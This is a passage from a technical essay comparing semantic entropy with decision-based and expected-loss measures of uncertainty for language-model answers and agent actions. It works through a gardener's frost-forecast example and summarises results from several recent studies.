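In *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026) also tell their grouping model to ignore hedges. For example, it should group "I guess Paris is the capital of France" with the plain statement. Yet their method is meant to add hedges that help readers judge how far to trust an answer. In one version, they sample several answers, measure the share in the largest meaning group, look up hedging phrases that convey about that level of confidence, and have a model rewrite the answer with them. Ignoring hedges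 makes sense for grouping, which aims to count how often the model gives each answer, but readers of the rewritten answer are supposed to take the hedge into account.

Yeh and colleagues' results also indicate when a user should pay attention to hedges. They used three language models to rate how confident each answer sounded, after checking that such ratings correlated well with human ones. In the original answers, apparent confidence was almost useless for separating right from wrong on MMLU (multiple-choice questions) and SQuAD 2.0 (reading comprehension), with average AUROCs of 0.51 and 0.50. It did somewhat better, at 0.61, on TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions. Rewriting the answers based on meaning groups raised the three figures to 0.64, 0.59 and 0.66. A gardener who knew that a model's hedges were uninformative would have no reason to act on "perhaps", so merging the hedged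 and plain answers would lose nothing. After the rewriting, the hedge is weak evidence about whether the answer is right, so ignoring it could lead to a worse decision.

Readers also assign different probabilities to the same hedge, so Yeh and colleagues represent the confidence a phrase conveys as a distribution over probabilities. Even two gardeners with identical plants might disagree about whether "perhaps 1 °C" is a reason to cover the plants.

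Strictly speaking, hedged and plain answers don't have the same meaning. "Perhaps it will be 1 °C" does not entail "it will be 1 °C", so a test requiring entailment in both directions would separate them, just as grouping by decision does for the cautious gardener. Yeh and colleagues' instruction defines equivalence as entailment in both directions, but the Paris example fails that test. Meaning and decision conflict here because a working rule treats the hedge as separate from the answer's "core meaning".

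### Different meanings and the same decision

Pairs such as −4 °C and −2 °C are probably much more common. They occur whenever an answer is more detailed than the decision requires. For example, one of van Rooy's questioners needed a full address, but another didn't.

Meaning and decision also disagree when two answers make the same main point but support it with different facts. Suppose one answer is "Yes, it will freeze, because the sky will be clear all night" and another is "Yes, it will freeze, because a cold front arrives at midnight". Neither entails the other, so a test applied to the complete texts would separate them, but both lead the gardener to cover the plants. Two texts entail each other only if every claim in each follows from the other, so the problem gets worse as answers get longer, and ten long answers with the same recommendation could easily form ten groups.

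The supporting facts may still matter for a different decision. A gardener who is out until 10 p.m. can still cover the plants in time if the cold arrives at midnight, but perhaps not if the temperature falls steadily from dusk. Someone who wants to know whether the model understands the weather also has a reason to separate the answers, because one of the explanations may be false.

### Matching rules in current work

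Researchers already group answers that differ in meaning, often while describing the groups as semantic. Till, Smeaton and colleagues (2025), in *Teaming LLMs to Detect and Mitigate Hallucinations*, combine answers from several language models and compute the entropy over groups that they describe as equivalent in meaning. The models write out their reasoning before answering, but responses are grouped only by whether they select the same multiple-choice option or, for mathematics, reach mathematically equal results. Two responses that choose option B for contradictory reasons therefore go into the same group.

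This rule is decision equivalence for someone whose only task is to mark an option on an answer sheet. The available actions are the options, and the utility depends only on whether the chosen option is correct. Till and colleagues give the practical reason that a simple program can apply the rule without using another model to judge meaning.

In *SAGE*, Shi, Zhang and Ye (2026) give a more principled argument for such rules. General similarity measures can treat the options A, B, C and D as similar, although at most one of them is right. They can do the same with the numbers 52, 53 and 54, or the expressions x + 1 and x + 2. The method therefore compares option labels for multiple-choice questions and normalised values for numerical answers, and checks symbolic answers for algebraic equivalence. For open questions, it can use either a list of accepted aliases or entailment in both directions.

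They do not discard the rest of the text, however. For each pair of responses they calculate

K = K_text^α × (c + (1 − c) K_answer)^β,

where K_text measures the general similarity of the responses, K_answer is 1 if the final answers match under the rule for the task and 0 otherwise, and α and β set the weight of each part. With c = 1, the task-specific rule has no effect and only general similarity counts. With c = 0, responses with different final answers have no similarity at all. Intermediate values allow differences in both the final answer and the reasoning to affect the uncertainty estimate.

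Shi, Zhang and Ye used these estimates to train a model to express its uncertainty in words, and compared the results with training on general similarity alone. On MMLU-Pro, a harder multiple-choice test, the rank correlation between the model's stated uncertainty and its errors was 0.57 with the task-specific rule and about zero without it. On mathematics problems, the rule made almost no difference, with correlations of 0.46 with it and 0.45 without it. They scored every answer for correctness, so they didn't test whether the rule would suit a user for whom some errors are worse than others.

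Medical question answering mixes the two relations even more. For multiple-choice questions, *Calibrated?* computes entropy over the selected options. For open questions, its instruction to group answers that share a drug class or management plan merges answers that a strict entailment test would separate. For example, ceftriaxone is one of the antibiotics called third-generation cephalosporins, so "give ceftriaxone" entails "give a third-generation cephalosporin", but the second answer does not entail the first.

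Merging the two answers makes sense for a doctor deciding between this class and another, but not for a pharmacist, who has to dispense a particular drug. For some infections, the choice within the class matters a great deal. Ceftazidime, which belongs to the same class, works against *Pseudomonas* bacteria, while ceftriaxone generally does not.

### The case for meaning as the default

Grouping by meaning doesn't require knowing who will use an answer. A company that releases a model can't list every gardener, road service and pharmacist who will consult it, let alone their utilities. Meaning groups also let researchers compare models across studies, because the groups don't change with the user.

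If two answers entail each other, they are true in exactly the same circumstances, so either both are correct or both are wrong. *Calibration Is Not Enough* relies on this when it requires answers with the same meaning to receive the same confidence. But answers that lead to the same decision can differ in truth. If the temperature falls to −2 °C, an answer of −4 °C was wrong even though the gardener was right to cover the plants because of it.

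This matters when researchers check whole groups for errors. For its open questions, *Calibrated?* picked one answer at random from each group, had a model judge whether it was correct, and applied the verdict to the whole group. This is sound if the answers in a group are all right or all wrong. Suppose a group contained both ceftriaxone and ceftazidime because they belong to the same class, but only ceftriaxone was correct. The verdict on both would then depend on which one was picked.

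Meaning groups are also useful when the same answers inform a later decision. If the gardener buys a fleece that protects plants down to −3 °C, the difference between −4 °C and −2 °C now matters. Someone who kept the six meaning groups can merge them in a new way, but someone who recorded only "cover" six times and "leave uncovered" four times can't recover the temperatures. This fails if the meaning groups already combine answers that the new decision separates, as happens when a procedure ignores hedges. Keeping the original texts avoids this problem.

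A critic can reply that judgements of entailment also depend on choices, such as how much background knowledge to assume. *Calibration Is Not Enough* includes "Paris" and "The capital of France" in its grouping instruction as an example of the same answer, which is correct only given a fact about geography. In a baseball example from Blume and colleagues, "The team failed because of a weak defence" is equivalent to "the team failed because of bad pitching or poor fielding" only for someone who knows that pitching and fielding are the two parts of defence. They also extend their framework to people who miss purely logical equivalences between complicated statements. A traveller who doesn't know the capital of France can buy a ticket after hearing "Paris" but not after hearing "the capital of France", even though a well-informed judge would group the two answers together.

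Grouping answers also requires choosing a level of detail. *Calibrated?* calls the grouping of open answers "inherently underdetermined" because several partitions can be valid, depending on the level of abstraction. A strict entailment test would settle the choice by separating a drug from its class, but many researchers consider that distinction too fine for their purposes. When they relax the test, they have to decide which differences to ignore, and they usually base that decision on what the answers are for, such as marking an exam or checking a diagnosis.

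The reply shows that grouping by meaning is not neutral, but it still requires fewer assumptions than grouping by decision. Both methods require assumptions about how a reader will interpret the answer, but grouping by decision also requires specifying the available actions and what the reader would do after each answer.

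## How the grouping changes entropy

Grouping the ten forecasts by the gardener's decision instead of by meaning reduces six groups to two, which changes the entropy. The entropy of answers grouped by decision can be called *decision entropy*. It uses the same formula as semantic entropy, −Σ p log p, but p is the probability of each action instead of each meaning. With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit, which is the entropy of a fair coin toss. The values of 0.94 and 0.33 for the Paris answers are 1.36 and 0.47 in bits.

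### Merging groups never raises entropy

Suppose two groups have probabilities p and q. As separate groups they contribute −p log p − q log q to the entropy. As a single group they contribute −(p + q) log(p + q). Merging them therefore lowers the entropy by

p log((p + q)/p) + q log((p + q)/q).

Neither fraction can be less than 1, so neither logarithm can be negative. Merging the two groups therefore lowers the entropy if both have nonzero probability and leaves it unchanged if one has zero probability. Any coarser partition can be made by merging groups two at a time, so making a partition coarser never raises its entropy.

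The ten forecasts have a semantic entropy of 2.45 bits. Merging −4 °C with −2 °C lowers this to 1.96 bits, and adding −1 °C to the same group lowers it to 1.57. Merging the three temperatures above zero then lowers it to 0.97 bits, the gardener's decision entropy. The road service's groups of nine and one have an entropy of 0.47 bits.

### The chain rule

The chain rule of entropy describes what happens to the difference. If the meaning groups are finer than the decision groups, each meaning m leads to exactly one decision d, so its probability is p(m) = p(d) × p(m | d). Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and averaging over the answers gives

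H(meaning) = H(decision) + H(meaning | decision).

The last term is the entropy of meanings within each decision, averaged over decisions weighted by their probabilities. Semantic entropy is thus decision entropy plus the average disagreement in meaning among answers that lead to the same action.

For the gardener, the six answers that lead to covered plants are −4 °C, −2 °C and −1 °C in shares of 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6, with an entropy of 1.46 bits. The other four have shares of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, with an entropy of 1.5. The average is 0.6 × 1.46 + 0.4 × 1.5 = 1.48, and adding the decision entropy of 0.97 gives 2.45 again. The same total divides differently for other people:

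| Decision-maker | Answers in each group | Decision entropy | Average entropy of meaning within each decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gardener who believes each forecast | 6 and 4 | 0.97 | 1.48 |
| Gardener who weighs it as evidence | 8 and 2 | 0.72 | 1.72 |
| Road service | 9 and 1 | 0.47 | 1.98 |
| Gardener in July, who never covers | 10 | 0 | 2.45 |

The gardener in the first row can ignore 1.48 bits of disagreement only while the choice is between covering the plants and leaving them uncovered. Suppose the gardener buys the fleece that protects plants down to −3 °C and decides to carry them indoors if the forecast is colder. The answers now fall into three groups, one for each action, with two, four and four answers. The decision entropy rises to 1.52 bits because 0.55 of the 1.48 bits that could be ignored before now affect the decision.

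A lower entropy doesn't mean the answers are more reliable. The highest possible entropy for k groups is log₂ k, which is 2.58 bits for six groups and 1 bit for two. The gardener's 0.97 bits is therefore close to the maximum, and the forecasts are almost evenly split on whether to cover the plants. A system that asks for human help when semantic entropy exceeds 1 bit would never ask if it used the same threshold for a choice between two actions. Neither entropy accounts for how bad a wrong action would be.

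The two measures can also rank questions in opposite orders. Suppose that on one night the ten samples are spread evenly over five temperatures between −9 °C and −3 °C, and on another night five are −1 °C and five are 1 °C. Semantic entropy is 2.32 bits on the first night and 1 bit on the second. But decision entropy is zero on the first night, because every answer leads the gardener to cover the plants, and 1 bit on the second, because only half the answers do.

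Small samples make entropy estimates too low, and the error is different for the two measures. For a model that can produce K groups, the average shortfall with N samples is very roughly (K − 1)/(2N) nats. With ten samples, this is about 0.36 bits for six groups but only 0.07 for two. Decision entropy is therefore easier to estimate when there are few actions, and the true gap between the two entropies is probably somewhat larger than the measured gap.

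### When the groups are not nested

This form of the chain rule fails if answers in the same meaning group lead to different decisions. Suppose a model answers "1 °C" five times and "perhaps 1 °C" five times. A procedure that ignores hedges puts all ten answers in one meaning group, so the entropy over meanings is zero. The cautious gardener covers the plants only after the hedged forecast, so the decision entropy is 1 bit.

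When the sample also contains different meanings that lead to the same decision, neither partition is finer and either entropy can be the larger. The general relation is

H(meaning) − H(decision) = H(meaning | decision) − H(decision | meaning).

The new term, H(decision | meaning), is the average entropy of the decisions within each meaning group. It is zero when the meaning groups are finer. Two nights with the same four answers show both outcomes:

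| | First night | Second night |
|---|---|---|
| Samples of "−4 °C" | 1 | 4 |
| Samples of "−2 °C" | 1 | 4 |
| Samples of "1 °C" | 5 | 1 |
| Samples of "perhaps 1 °C" | 3 | 1 |
| Semantic entropy, ignoring hedges | 0.92 | 1.52 |
| Decision entropy | 1.00 | 0.47 |

On the first night, most of the disagreement that matters to the gardener is between the hedged and plain forecasts, which the procedure has merged. A researcher couldn't tell from the semantic entropy of 0.92 alone that the gardener faces an even split. On the second night, most of the disagreement is between −4 °C and −2 °C, a difference the gardener can ignore.

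A strict entailment test would make the meaning groups even finer. Semantic entropy on the first night would then be 1.69 bits, with 1.00 bit from decision entropy and 0.69 bits from disagreement within the decisions. But a strict test doesn't help with the gardener who misreads "30 °F".

### Entropy over an agent's actions

To group free-text answers by decision, a researcher has to work out what the reader would do after each one. This step is mostly unnecessary for an agent, a language model that acts through tools such as a search engine or a database, because its outputs are already actions. The researcher still has to decide when two actions count as the same.

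The chain rule also applies to an agent's sequence of actions. The entropy of the sequence is the entropy of the first step plus the average entropy of each later step given the steps before it. *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (Oh, Park et al., 2026) applies this to a complete run. The total is the uncertainty in the user's request plus, for every turn, the uncertainty in the agent's action and in the response from the user or tool. In the paper's tests on two sets of customer-service tasks, a simpler measure that averages the entropy of individual tokens, with no grouping, predicted failure poorly, with AUROCs between 0.47 and 0.66.

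*UProp* (Duan, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2025) uses the chain rule to split the entropy of a single decision into the part that remains when the earlier decisions are fixed and the part inherited from variation in those earlier decisions. Suppose an agent looking for a key goes to the kitchen or the bedroom with equal probability, and then opens the only drawer in the room. The second action has an entropy of 1 bit, because the agent opens the kitchen drawer in half the runs and the bedroom drawer in the other half. All of this entropy is inherited, because once the agent is in a room, it has only one drawer to open. Comparing the second actions of different runs would wrongly suggest that the agent was undecided about which drawer to open.

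### Comparing actions at the same state

In *GraphACM*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) deal with this problem by comparing actions only when two runs have reached the same state. A state includes the agent's current situation and a summary of what it has already done or learned. In WebShop, a benchmark that gives shopping instructions for a simulated online store, the state consists of the current page, the selected options and the product pages opened so far. They ran each of three models (GPT-5.4-mini, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B) ten times on every task in WebShop, ALFWorld (household tasks in a text-based environment) and AppWorld (tasks that require calls to apps' programming interfaces).

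Each state's score is the proportion of pairs of runs that took the same action with the same arguments. A state that only one run reached scores zero. The method then combines these scores into one score for the task, giving more weight to states that more runs visited and adjusting for run length.

In one ALFWorld task, the agent had to put a saltshaker on a cabinet, and Qwen3.8-27B succeeded in all ten runs. Five runs began by looking around and five went straight to the first countertop, so only 20 of the 45 pairs of runs (0.44) agreed on the first action. All ten later reached the second countertop and took identical actions from then on. A method that compared whole sequences would still count runs that began differently as different.

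The agreement score is closely related to entropy. If an agent takes each action a with probability p(a), two independent runs agree with probability Σ p(a)². The negative logarithm of this sum is the Rényi entropy of order two. Merging groups can't lower the probability of agreement, because (p + q)² is never less than p² + q². If we treat the shares of the ten frost answers as probabilities, two independent forecasts have the same meaning with probability 0.20. They lead the gardener to the same action with probability 0.52, and the road service with probability 0.82.

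Ma and colleagues counted a task as successful if at least half of its ten runs succeeded. AUROC measures how well the consistency score ranks successful tasks above failed ones. The score's AUROC averaged 0.811 over the nine combinations of model and benchmark. Entropy over whole action sequences, grouping only identical sequences together, reached 0.632. Asking the model how confident it was in each run gave 0.769.

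On AppWorld, the entropy over whole sequences performed close to chance, at 0.48 to 0.53, probably because runs averaged 16 to 28 steps and nearly every run had a unique sequence. Ten different sequences always give the maximum entropy of 3.32 bits, whether the runs differ in one step or in all of them. But the gap between 0.632 and 0.811 can't be attributed to group size alone, because the new method also aligns the states and gives credit for partial agreement.

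A second experiment changed only the rule for matching actions. In place of requiring the same action name and the same arguments, Ma and colleagues required only the same name, which gives a coarser partition of the actions. The average AUROC fell to 0.794. The averages over the three models in each benchmark are:

| Benchmark | Same name and arguments | Same name only |
|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 0.930 | 0.879 |
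| AppWorld | 0.831 | 0.837 |
| WebShop | 0.673 | 0.667 |

In ALFWorld, "go to" accounts for 41–60% of all steps, and most of the decision is where to go. In AppWorld, each model called between 173 and 227 different functions, whose names already distinguish most operations. Also matching the arguments may separate calls that differ only in minor details. The overall difference is modest, and about two thirds of it comes from GPT-5.4-mini on ALFWorld. On WebShop, matching by name alone was slightly better for Gemma but worse for the other two models.

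The coarser rule makes actions agree at least as often at every state, but it predicted success better in some settings and worse in others. The difference seems to depend on whether the merged actions would have had different consequences.

Under either rule, agreement predicted success less well on WebShop than on the other benchmarks. Some tasks that failed in all ten runs still had high consistency scores. Ma and colleagues suggest this happens because shopping tasks follow a fixed pattern of searching, opening a product, choosing options and buying, so runs that buy the wrong product can look much alike.

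### Whole runs, final answers and outcomes

A complete record of a run includes its final answer, so grouping runs by their complete records is finer than grouping them by final answer. By the chain rule, the entropy of the records equals the entropy of the answers plus the average entropy of the records that share an answer. The second term matters when an agent deletes files or sends emails along the way, but a user who only wants a fact looked up can ignore it.

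Counting distinct sequences of tool calls can exaggerate how much an agent's runs differ. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) reports between 1.6 and 3.3 distinct sequences in ten runs. Even where there were more than two, the sequences often used mostly the same tools in a slightly different order.

The number of distinct action sequences is still related to accuracy. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, Mehta (2026) ran four models ten times on each of 200 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from several documents. The models could search, retrieve a document, or finish with an answer. Accuracy was 82–87% on questions where a model used at most two distinct sequences of actions, and 41–65% where it used four or more. The gap was largest for Gemini 3 Pro (86.5% against 41.2%) and smallest for Llama 3.1 70B (82.3% against 64.7%).

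Question difficulty explains part of the link between consistency and accuracy, since hard questions can make an agent both less consistent and less accurate. After adjusting for difficulty, Mehta still found a link for three of the models but found none for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Mehta's results also let us compare ways of grouping the same runs. The entropy of the final answers best predicted wrong answers for Llama, GPT-5 and Claude, with AUROCs of 0.71, 0.69 and 0.62. For Gemini, the best predictor was the number of distinct action sequences, at 0.78. Agreement on the second action did worse, between 0.49 and 0.60, although Llama's runs had already taken different actions on half the questions by that point. This may be because two runs can begin with different searches and still find the same document.

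Mehta found the same weakness as on WebShop. Between 5.5% and 10% of questions had at most two distinct sequences and a wrong majority answer. These questions made up 61% of Claude's errors but 25% of Llama's, so disagreement between runs would reveal a smaller share of mistakes for Claude, the more consistent model. A majority vote of three runs improved accuracy by no more than two percentage points. Answering only when all three runs agreed raised accuracy to 87–88% for Claude, GPT-5 and Llama, but left 38–46% of the questions unanswered.

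Bouchard and Chauhan (2026), in *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence*, compared agreement in an agent's words with agreement in its actions. They tested five models on four sets of tasks in which the agent deals with a user and calls tools, and compared one main run of each task with three further runs. They measured agreement in three ways:

| What the runs had to agree on | Average AUROC for predicting success |
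|---|---|
| Closing message to the user, checked for contradictions | 0.603 |
| Types of action taken | 0.705 |
| Outcome for the user, as judged by another model | 0.686 |

The closing message did worst, perhaps because it is often only the agent's account of what it has done. The small advantage of action types over outcomes may not be real, because the averages use the best measure of each kind for each model and task set, and action types had four measures while the other kinds had one each.

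The same study helps explain why agreement predicts success. On the customer-service tasks, the judge found the same outcome in 95% of pairs where both runs had succeeded, but in only 40% of pairs where both had failed. There are usually more ways to fail than to succeed. But when most runs fail, agreement can predict failure instead. GPT-4o-mini succeeded on only 11% of the telecom tasks, and agreement on outcomes had an AUROC of 0.34 there, which is worse than guessing.

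### Function calls and the missing comparison

The closest test of grouping by meaning against grouping by decisions concerns function calls, the short pieces of code with which a model operates a tool. The calls divide(numerator=19, denominator=53) and divide(denominator=53, numerator=19) are different texts, but they make the computer do the same thing. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling*, Ye, Aichberger and colleagues (2026) grouped sampled calls with an entailment model, by exact text match, and with a parser that ignores the order of named arguments. The parser groups calls by decision equivalence, where the decision is what the software does when it carries out the call.

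In a trial with one model, entropy identified wrong calls with an AUROC of 0.60 using entailment groups and 0.75 using exact matching. Across eight models, the AUROC was 0.74 with the parser's groups and 0.72 with exact matching. The parser did better on eight of the ten task sets, but slightly worse on a set that included requests no available function could satisfy.

Ye and colleagues conclude that textual entailment is the wrong relation for structured outputs. The poor result may come from the entailment model, which is meant for ordinary sentences, rather than from using meaning as the criterion. Two calls to the same function with the same inputs also mean the same thing to a programmer, so the experiment doesn't separate shared meaning from shared downstream decisions.

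Better grouping didn't make entropy outperform a simpler measure, the probability of the model's single most likely call, which had an AUROC of 0.76 and requires no extra samples. Tokens in the calls had an average probability of 0.97, compared with 0.71 on a set of ordinary questions, so ten sampled calls often differed only in punctuation, even when the call was wrong.

These experiments either change how finely researchers match actions or compare an agent's words with its behaviour. None of them groups the same free-text answers by meaning and then by decision to compare the two entropies, and no published study appears to have done so. *Calibrated?* mixes the two criteria in a single grouping, so it does not compare them.

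Such a comparison would need to count wrong forecasts and wrong actions separately, since a wrong forecast can still lead to the right action. Semantic entropy would probably be better at predicting wrong forecasts, and decision entropy at predicting wrong actions. A study that scored both measures only on factual accuracy would favour grouping by meaning.

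## Measuring uncertainty by expected loss

Decision entropy ignores how much loss a wrong action would cause. Suppose covering the plants causes the gardener a loss of 5, and any frost on uncovered plants causes a loss of 100. On Monday, six of the ten sampled forecasts are below zero, and on Tuesday only one is. If the gardener treats these shares as probabilities of frost, leaving the plants uncovered has an expected loss of 60 on Monday and 10 on Tuesday. Covering them has a loss of 5 on either night, so the gardener should cover them on both.

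The decision entropy is 0.97 bits on Monday and 0.47 on Tuesday, although the best action and its expected loss are the same on both days. On Tuesday, nine of the ten forecasts, taken individually, favor leaving the plants uncovered, but covering them is still the best action given all ten because the small chance of a large loss outweighs the majority.

### Bayes risk

The expected loss of the best available action is the *Bayes risk*. If L(a, w) is the loss from action a in state w (a utility with its sign reversed) and P(w) is the probability of that state, the Bayes risk is

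R(P) = minₐ Σ P(w) L(a, w), summed over the states w.

For a gardener who puts the chance of frost at p, the lowest expected loss is the smaller of 5 and 100p. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2025) traces the use of this quantity as a measure of uncertainty to the statisticians Morris DeGroot (1962) and Philip Dawid (1998).

*Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory* (Grünwald and Dawid, 2004) calls the Bayes risk a generalised entropy, because it equals Shannon entropy when the loss is logarithmic. In that case the action is to state a probability q(w) for every state w, and the loss is −log q(w) for the state that occurs. The expected loss of stating q is −Σ P(w) log q(w). This exceeds the Shannon entropy of P by Σ P(w) log(P(w)/q(w)), which is never negative and is zero only if q equals P. The best action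 is therefore to state P, and its expected loss is the Shannon entropy, −Σ P(w) log P(w).

Zero-one loss gives a simpler measure. The decision-maker names one state and loses 1 if that state is wrong and 0 if it is right. Naming w has an expected loss of 1 − P(w), so the best choice is the most probable state, and the Bayes risk is 1 minus that state's probability.

The same beliefs can therefore have very different Bayes risks. Treating the shares of the original ten frost forecasts as probabilities gives:

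| Task | Loss | Best action | Bayes risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| State a probability for each temperature | −log₂ of the probability stated for the true one | State one's own probabilities | 2.45 bits |
| Name the exact temperature | 1 if wrong, 0 if right | −2 °C | 0.70 |
| Estimate the temperature | Squared error | −0.6 °C, the mean | 7.24, the variance |
| Protect the plants | 5 for covering, 100 for frost on uncovered plants | Cover | 5 |

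The first row is the semantic entropy of the forecasts. Semantic entropy therefore also corresponds to a decision problem, in which someone states a probability for each meaning and is scored with a logarithmic penalty. Few people who consult a language model have that task. Decision entropy is the Bayes risk for someone who has to predict which action the next sampled answer would lead to. The costs of frost and of covering don't appear in the result because this person is predicting the action, not choosing it.

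For any fixed action, the expected loss is linear in the probabilities. The Bayes risk is the lowest of these expected losses, so it is a concave function of the probabilities. New information therefore never raises it on average, though a single piece of news can. For example, if a report raises the chance of frost from 1% to 10%, the gardener's Bayes risk rises from 1 to 5.

Conversely, DeGroot's later article *Changes in Utility as Information* states that every suitably regular convex value function arises from some decision problem. The value function is the best expected utility, so it is convex, whereas the Bayes risk is concave. Choosing an uncertainty measure of this kind therefore amounts to choosing a decision problem, even if no one writes it down.

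### A stated loss fixes the measure

Machine-learning researchers have proposed many measures of uncertainty, including entropies, variances and distances between probability distributions. Bickford Smith and colleagues argue that the decision-maker's loss determines which measure to use. In their account, the decision-maker's preferences determine a loss for each action in each state. The best action is the one with the lowest expected loss under the decision-maker's beliefs, and that expected loss is the uncertainty. Two people with the same beliefs but different losses should therefore often use different measures, so one may need the variance and the other the entropy.

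This approach requires specifying a loss, and Bickford Smith and his co-authors acknowledge that it can be hard to know what the loss should be. But a rough figure is often enough to choose the action. With a 10% chance of frost, covering is best as long as the loss from frost would be more than 50, so the gardener doesn't need to know whether it is 80 or 200.

Rough probabilities can also be enough to make the right decision. Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2024), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty with Proper Scoring Rules*, describe a classifier whose only information is that the probability of "positive" is above one half. It should predict "positive" whatever the exact probability, so the right decision is certain even though the outcome may be close to a coin toss. Similarly, a gardener who knows only that the chance of frost is between 10% and 60% should cover the plants.

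A low Bayes risk doesn't show that the beliefs are accurate. Suppose none of the ten forecasts is below zero, but frost follows on 8% of such nights. A gardener who trusts the forecasts has a Bayes risk of zero, leaves the plants uncovered and loses 8 on average. Someone who knew about the 8% would cover them and lose 5. Bickford Smith and colleagues distinguish three quantities: the model's own uncertainty (0 here), its performance (8), and the loss that remains even with correct probabilities (5). The difference of 3 between the last two is the extra loss from acting on wrong beliefs. It can be measured only by comparing the forecasts with real outcomes, so they warn against using a model's uncertainty alone to decide whether to trust the model.

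### What a check is worth

The Bayes risk is 5 on both Monday and Tuesday, so it doesn't show on which night a better forecast would help more. With perfect information, the gardener would cover the plants only if frost was coming, and the expected loss would be 0.6 × 5 = 3 on Monday and 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 on Tuesday. Perfect information is therefore worth 5 − 3 = 2 on Monday and 5 − 0.5 = 4.5 on Tuesday. Checking helps more on Tuesday, even though its entropy is lower, because covering the plants will probably turn out to be unnecessary.

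| Chance of frost | Decision entropy (bits) | Bayes risk | Value of perfect information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.08 | 1 | 0.95 |
| 5% | 0.29 | 5 | 4.75 |
| 10% | 0.47 | 5 | 4.50 |
| 50% | 1.00 | 5 | 2.50 |
| 60% | 0.97 | 5 | 2.00 |
| 90% | 0.47 | 5 | 0.50 |

Entropy peaks at a probability of 50%, where the outcome is hardest to predict, while the value of information peaks at 5%, where the two actions are equally good. Entropy is the same at 10% and 90%, but perfect information is worth nine times as much at 10% as at 90%.

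The value of perfect information is also the expected *regret* of the best action. Regret is the loss from an action minus the lowest loss possible in the state that occurs. Covering the plants on a night without frost has a regret of 5, and leaving them uncovered in a frost has a regret of 100 − 5 = 95. On Tuesday, the expected regret is 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 for covering and 0.1 × 95 = 9.5 for not covering. Replacing losses with regrets never changes the best action, and it turns the Bayes risk into the value of perfect information. For zero-one loss and log loss, the Bayes risk already equals the value of perfect information, because the best action in each state has no loss.

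Real checks are imperfect, which can widen the gap between what a check is worth on the two nights. Suppose the gardener can consult a second forecast that is right 90% of the time, whether or not frost is coming. On Tuesday, a forecast of frost raises the chance from 10% to 50%, and a forecast of no frost lowers it to about 1.2%, low enough for the gardener to leave the plants uncovered. The average loss falls from 5 to 1.9, so the second forecast is worth 3.1. On Monday, a forecast of no frost still leaves a 14% chance, so the gardener covers the plants whatever the second forecast is, and it is worth nothing, like Marschak's barometer when missing the appointment would do little harm.

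All these values depend on the gardener's probabilities. If no forecast is below zero, the gardener puts the value of checking at zero, even if frost follows on 8% of such nights and perfect information would reduce the average loss from 8 to 0.4. More generally, Bickford Smith and colleagues explain that a system usually has to simulate new data with its own model to estimate how much the data would reduce the expected loss, so the estimate is only as good as the simulation.

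### Utility as a similarity score

The gardener has two actions and two relevant states, but most requests to a language model don't come with a short list of either. Wang and Holmes (2024), in *On Subjective Uncertainty Quantification and Calibration in Natural Language Generation*, apply the same theory to free text by treating the response as the action and the correct response as the unknown state. They assume that a similarity score S(y′, y; I) measures the user's utility from receiving y′ when y is a correct response to the prompt I. The score could be a standard measure of translation quality or a rating from a language model instructed to compare two answers.

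Nobody knows the correct response in advance, so the method uses the model's own distribution over responses, p_M, as the beliefs about it. The loss is r = −S, which users can shift or rescale as they like. The uncertainty is the Bayes risk,

R(I) = min E[r(y′, y; I)],

where the minimum is over the candidate responses y′ and the expectation is over responses y drawn from p_M. In practice, one set of samples can serve as candidates and another as stand-ins for the correct response. The procedure averages each candidate's loss over the stand-ins and takes the lowest average. The candidate with that average is also the best response to give, and choosing it is called minimum Bayes risk decoding.

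Semantic equivalence is the special case in which the loss is 0 if two responses have the same meaning and 1 otherwise. The Bayes risk is then one minus the share of responses in the largest meaning group, or 0.70 for the ten frost forecasts. This measure uses the same groups as semantic entropy but summarises them differently, because semantic entropy requires log loss.

The right measure also depends on how the system picks its response. Many systems return one random sample, whose expected loss is 1 − Σ p², the probability that two independent samples differ in meaning. For the frost forecasts, this is 0.80. Wang and Holmes conclude that each way of picking a response should have its own matching measure. Researchers had previously tried many ways of combining similarity scores into one number, and Wang and Holmes consider it an advantage that one can be chosen using decision theory.

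The gardener's greenhouse heater was a problem for grouping because "nearly as good" is not transitive. This method averages losses, so it doesn't need a partition, and no one has to decide whether 1 °C and 2 °C count as the same. If each degree of error adds 1 to the loss, any setting from −2 °C to −1 °C is best for the ten forecasts, with an expected loss of 2.2.

The score S can also represent the decision about the plants, if it is the utility of acting on y′ when y is correct. On Tuesday, the single forecast below zero has an expected loss of 5 and each of the other nine has an expected loss of 10, so minimum Bayes risk decoding would return the forecast of frost. This would protect the plants, but it would mislead a gardener who took it as the likely weather. Reporting a 10% chance of frost would support the same action without misleading the gardener.

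Wang and Holmes make two objections to using shared meaning for every task. The first is that responses with the same answer can differ in meaning because their supporting facts differ, as in the two frost forecasts. If a model gives the same answer ten times but justifies it with different facts each time, the semantic entropy can be 3.32 bits, the same as for ten conflicting answers. An uncertainty score that compares only the answers would be zero.

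Their other example is style transfer, which means rewriting a text in a different style while keeping its content. Suppose a model has to make a casual message formal, and five of its ten attempts are still casual. If all ten keep the content, they form one meaning group and the semantic entropy is zero, even though half the attempts have failed.

Extracting the final answer before testing for entailment lets semantic entropy ignore supporting facts. This doesn't help with style transfer, where the relevant difference is not one of meaning. But expected loss requires a similarity score, and choosing one involves the same judgement about which differences matter as choosing a grouping rule. If a language model computes the score, its mistakes also affect the result.

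*Task-Awareness Improves LLM Generations and Uncertainty* (Tomov, Fuchsgruber and Günnemann, 2026) first converts each response into a form that suits the task, such as a label, a set or a graph. The response with the lowest expected loss can then be one that the model never produced. In the paper's example, a model is asked three times which oceans border the USA, and answers "Pacific" once, "Atlantic" once and "Indian" once. If each ocean wrongly included or left out adds 1 to the loss, naming any one of them has an expected loss of 1.33 and naming none has an expected loss of 1, so the best response is the empty set, which amounts to declining to answer.

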